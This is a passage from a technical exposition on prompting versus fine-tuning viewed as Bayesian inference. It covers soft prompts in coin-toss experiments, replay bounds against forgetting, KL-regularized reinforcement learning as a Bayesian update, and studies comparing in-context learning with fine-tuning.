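Genewein and colleagues compared four kinds of prefix with five ways of tuning weights. They trained an LSTM and a one-layer transformer on 100-toss sequences from coins with uniformly drawn biases, adapted each network to a target using 50-toss sequences, and tested it on 200 tosses. Every prefix had six positions. For token prefixes, they tried all 64 sequences of heads and tails. Two other methods tuned the two numbers that normally encode heads or tails at each position. One required the numbers to be probabilities, and the other left them unrestricted. Soft prompting tuned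 128 numbers per position.

When the target was the 0.2 coin, soft prompting was the only prefix method that reached optimal performance, and it did so in both networks. Token prefixes could not reach it because six tosses are too little evidence. For an exact predictor, the best six-token prefix is one head and five tails, which gives a forecast of 0.25. By direct calculation, this prefix reduces the expected regret over 50 tosses from about 2.1 bits to 0.8. Most weight-tuning methods also did very well.

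A soft prompt can exceed this limit because it doesn't have to act as six tosses' worth of evidence. In both trained networks, Genewein and colleagues found that one main direction of the activations tracked the number of tosses and another the ratio of heads to tails. An ordinary token moves the network one step along the first direction. A tuned vector can push the activations much further, to a state that would otherwise require a long sequence. In the experiment, the network remained stable after such inputs, with only minor losses up to 200 tosses. The theorem doesn't guarantee this stability, because the inputs never occurred in training.

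When the target was an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no prefix method reached the optimum. Soft prompting helped but left a gap, even with a prefix of 25 positions. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the transformer's attention weights. In the LSTM, two of the methods that tune only the embedding or output layers also reached it. This is probably because a prefix changes the network's state but not its update rule, and the two-coin target requires a different rule from the one learned on coins with uniformly drawn biases.

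This limit is a theorem for token prompts to an exact predictor but an experimental finding for soft prompts, and a further experiment suggests caution about extending that finding. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random, untrained weights. Its forecasts on the two-coin mixture came surprisingly close to optimal, although performance fell quickly after 50 tosses. The same procedure did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM. A transformer can attend to the prefix at every later step, so the tuned vectors act partly like extra weights, while an LSTM reads them once and then updates its memory.

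The advantage of soft prompts over other tuned prefixes may also depend on the set-up. The embeddings here had 128 dimensions and the raw inputs only two, whereas in large language models the vocabulary is usually larger than the embedding. Genewein and colleagues still expect soft prompts to beat handwritten ones at that scale if there is enough data for tuning.

### Replaying old data

Fine-tuning on the target alone can destroy what the predictor learned earlier, as with the network that always forecasts 0.7. A common remedy, called replay, is to mix some of the original training data into the new data. Li and Teng derive a guarantee for replay from their bound for a changed mix of tasks.

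Let $w$ be the original prior with mixture $\xi$, and let $q$ be the distribution of target tasks, with mixture $\xi_q$. If a share $\lambda$ of the fine-tuning sequences comes from the target, the new prior and its mixture are

$$\tilde w = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)w, \qquad \tilde\xi = \lambda\,\xi_q + (1-\lambda)\,\xi.$$

Neither term is negative, so $q(\tau) \le \tilde w(\tau)/\lambda$ and $w(\tau) \le \tilde w(\tau)/(1-\lambda)$ for every task. No target task is therefore more than $1/\lambda$ times as probable in a test on the target as in fine-tuning, and no old task more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as probable in a test on the old prior. Suppose the fine-tuned network's excess loss on the new mixture is at most $\eta$ bits. Putting these two ratios into the earlier bound limits how far its average regret can exceed that of the ideal predictor for each set of tasks:

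$$\text{target: } \frac{e}{e-1}\Bigl(\log_2\frac1\lambda+\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\Bigr), \qquad \text{old: } \frac{e}{e-1}\Bigl(\log_2\frac1{1-\lambda}+\frac{\eta}{1-\lambda}\Bigr).$$

For an exact predictor, $\eta$ is zero and the leading constant is unnecessary, because $\tilde\xi \ge \lambda\,\xi_q$ limits the extra loss to $\log_2(1/\lambda)$. The table gives the bounds in bits, summed over a whole sequence.

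| Share of target data | Target, exact predictor | Old tasks, exact predictor | Target, $\eta = 1$ | Old tasks, $\eta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 169 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 2.0 | 21 |

An exact predictor loses very little at any of these shares. Suppose 90% of the fine-tuning sequences come from the 0.7 coin and 10% from uniformly drawn coins. The optimal predictor then starts with a forecast of 0.68 and infers from the tosses which kind of coin produced them. On the old coins, it loses on average a total of at most 3.32 bits more than before fine-tuning. The predictor fine-tuned without replay loses that much on a fair coin within 27 tosses and keeps losing. Replay thus adds the target to the prior instead of replacing the prior, as fine-tuning on the target alone would.

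With an approximate predictor, the choice of $\lambda$ matters much more, because a small share of the mixture magnifies the effect of $\eta$. The old-task bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches one, so there is no guarantee without replay. Li and Teng assume that fine-tuning reaches the accuracy $\eta$ on the new mixture. Their result does not predict how long that takes or how much a network forgets before then.

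### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

Replay keeps log loss as the objective. Much post-training instead uses reinforcement learning, where the model generates whole answers $y$ and receives a reward $r(y)$ for each, and the theorem about log loss no longer applies. But one widely used objective still has a Bayesian form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the problem that pure reward maximization puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers. Engineers prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The objective for the new model $\pi$ is

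$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence uses natural logarithms. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $\pi_0$ and substituting it into the objective gives the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

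$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. For example, if a model gives two answers probability 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then with $\beta = 1$ the rewarded answer has probability 0.73 under $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors.

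This is a posterior over answers, however, while the posterior in the rest of the theory is over tasks. Writing $\pi_0$ as a mixture of tasks connects them:

$$\pi^*(y) = \sum_\tau \frac{w(\tau)Z_\tau}{Z}\cdot\frac{P_\tau(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\tau}, \qquad Z_\tau=\sum_y P_\tau(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Fine-tuning with a reward changes each task's weight and distribution. For example, with ten tosses from the two-coin prior and a reward that doubles a sequence's weight for every head, the 0.8 coin becomes a coin with bias 0.89 and the 0.2 coin becomes one with bias 0.33. The weight on the first coin rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Like Bayes' rule, this update cannot give probability to a sequence that had none.

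Korbak and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning minimizes $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with the model first, whereas log loss in supervised training minimizes a divergence with the target first. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target, so the order matters only if the network can't represent the target. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins over ten tosses, and the network can represent only a coin with a fixed bias. Log loss leads to a bias of 0.5, a compromise between the coins. The reinforcement learning divergence leads to a bias near 0.2 or near 0.8, which fits one half of the target and leaves out the other.

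### One formula for three kinds of learning

The September 2026 paper *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* extends this idea to in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its scheme, each method defines a posterior from a reference model and a signal, such as examples or rewards, and then fits a network to that posterior. Several of the links are mathematically sound, but the full chain also depends on assumptions.

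| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The posterior predictive minimizes expected log loss | Proved |
| $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus the KL penalty | Proved |
| Fine-tuning on answers from $\pi_0$, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, minimizes $D(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | Proved |
| A pretrained transformer computes the posterior predictive in context | Assumed, given enough capacity and successful training |
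| Supervised fine-tuning data are samples from that posterior predictive | Assumed |
| Practical reinforcement learning reaches $\pi^*$ | Not claimed |

The assumption about fine-tuning data matters most for comparing prompts with weight changes. It holds if someone collects a model's answers to prompts that contain examples, then trains a network to give the same answers without the examples. But ordinary fine-tuning data come from people, documents or another model, and may not resemble what the original model would predict from any context. The paper also describes reinforcement learning algorithms as approximately minimizing a KL divergence with the target distribution as its first argument, although the penalized objective puts the target second, as Korbak and colleagues identified.

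Two methods can share an ideal target and still update a model's weights differently. The paper compared weight updates in Qwen3-4B by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored 1.000 when the sampled answers stayed close to the reference model, and 0.11 to 0.36 when they did not. GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning scored only 0.1 to 0.2 even when the answers stayed close. The paper therefore claims equivalence only for the objectives and the general form of the updates.

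### Learning the same facts in context and in weights

If prompting and fine-tuning led to the same posterior, a model should draw similar conclusions from the same information either way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. One dataset described fictional celebrities, for example as the director of an invented film. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and in the test the model was given the description and had to choose from four names.

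The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its context, but after fine-tuning on the same data its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training set also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to end a sentence, so it always chose those names over the correct one, whatever the description.

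Comparing the two kinds of update shows how this can happen. Conditioning an exact predictor on a text $x$ changes the log probability of a continuation $y$ in context $c$ by

$$\ln\frac{\xi(y\mid x,c)}{\xi(y\mid c)},$$

which depends only on how $x$, $c$ and $y$ occur together in the training distribution. If documents that state a fact in one direction often use it later in the other, the change is large. A small gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on $x$ changes the same log probability by approximately

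$$\varepsilon\;\nabla_\theta \ln q(y\mid c)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ln q(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This depends on whether the two predictions use the same weights in the same way. A step that makes a description more probable after a name may do nothing for the name after the description, and it may alter forecasts in contexts where $x$ is irrelevant.

Repeated gradient steps also weigh evidence differently from conditioning. After conditioning on one sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails, the predictor with the uniform prior gives the next toss a 0.696 probability of heads. An unrestricted network fine-tuned to the lowest loss on that single sequence would memorize it and predict each of its tosses with certainty. However, gradient descent can learn a task that had zero prior probability, which conditioning cannot do.

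Lampinen and colleagues found smaller differences between the two methods on other data. Context still beat fine-tuning on reversed comparisons between nonsense words, but it helped less. In a larger dataset about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts supported them. Questions about categories that appeared only once in the training data remained hard with either method. The researchers tested one model family, so these gaps may differ in size in newer models.

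One study improved fine-tuning by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the data in its context, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuned performance rose to match in-context learning and often exceeded it. The added sentences contain no new facts, but they train the model directly on conclusions it can reach when the data is in its context.

*Algorithmic Compression* describes the advantage of prompting over fine-tuning as consistent with the Bayesian account, since a prompt uses the whole learned posterior while fine-tuning may overfit to a narrow set of tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. The theory specifies the best predictor for a given training distribution, and it would not have been refuted if fine-tuning had generalized better.

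Fine-tuning does outperform in-context learning in some settings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from artificial grammars, either in context or as fine-tuning data. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other grammars. In-context performance varied with the model and with the tokens that made up the strings, while fine-tuning was robust to both.

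Both sets of results would make sense if how well prompting works depends on the prior. Reversing a stated relation is common in ordinary text, so pretraining probably supplies that ability and a prompt only has to elicit it. An arbitrary grammar over digits is much less like anything in web text, so fine-tuning should have the advantage there because it can add tasks to the prior. Ghosh and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning ranked strings similarly while a model had only partly learned a grammar, and that the rankings diverged as it learned more.
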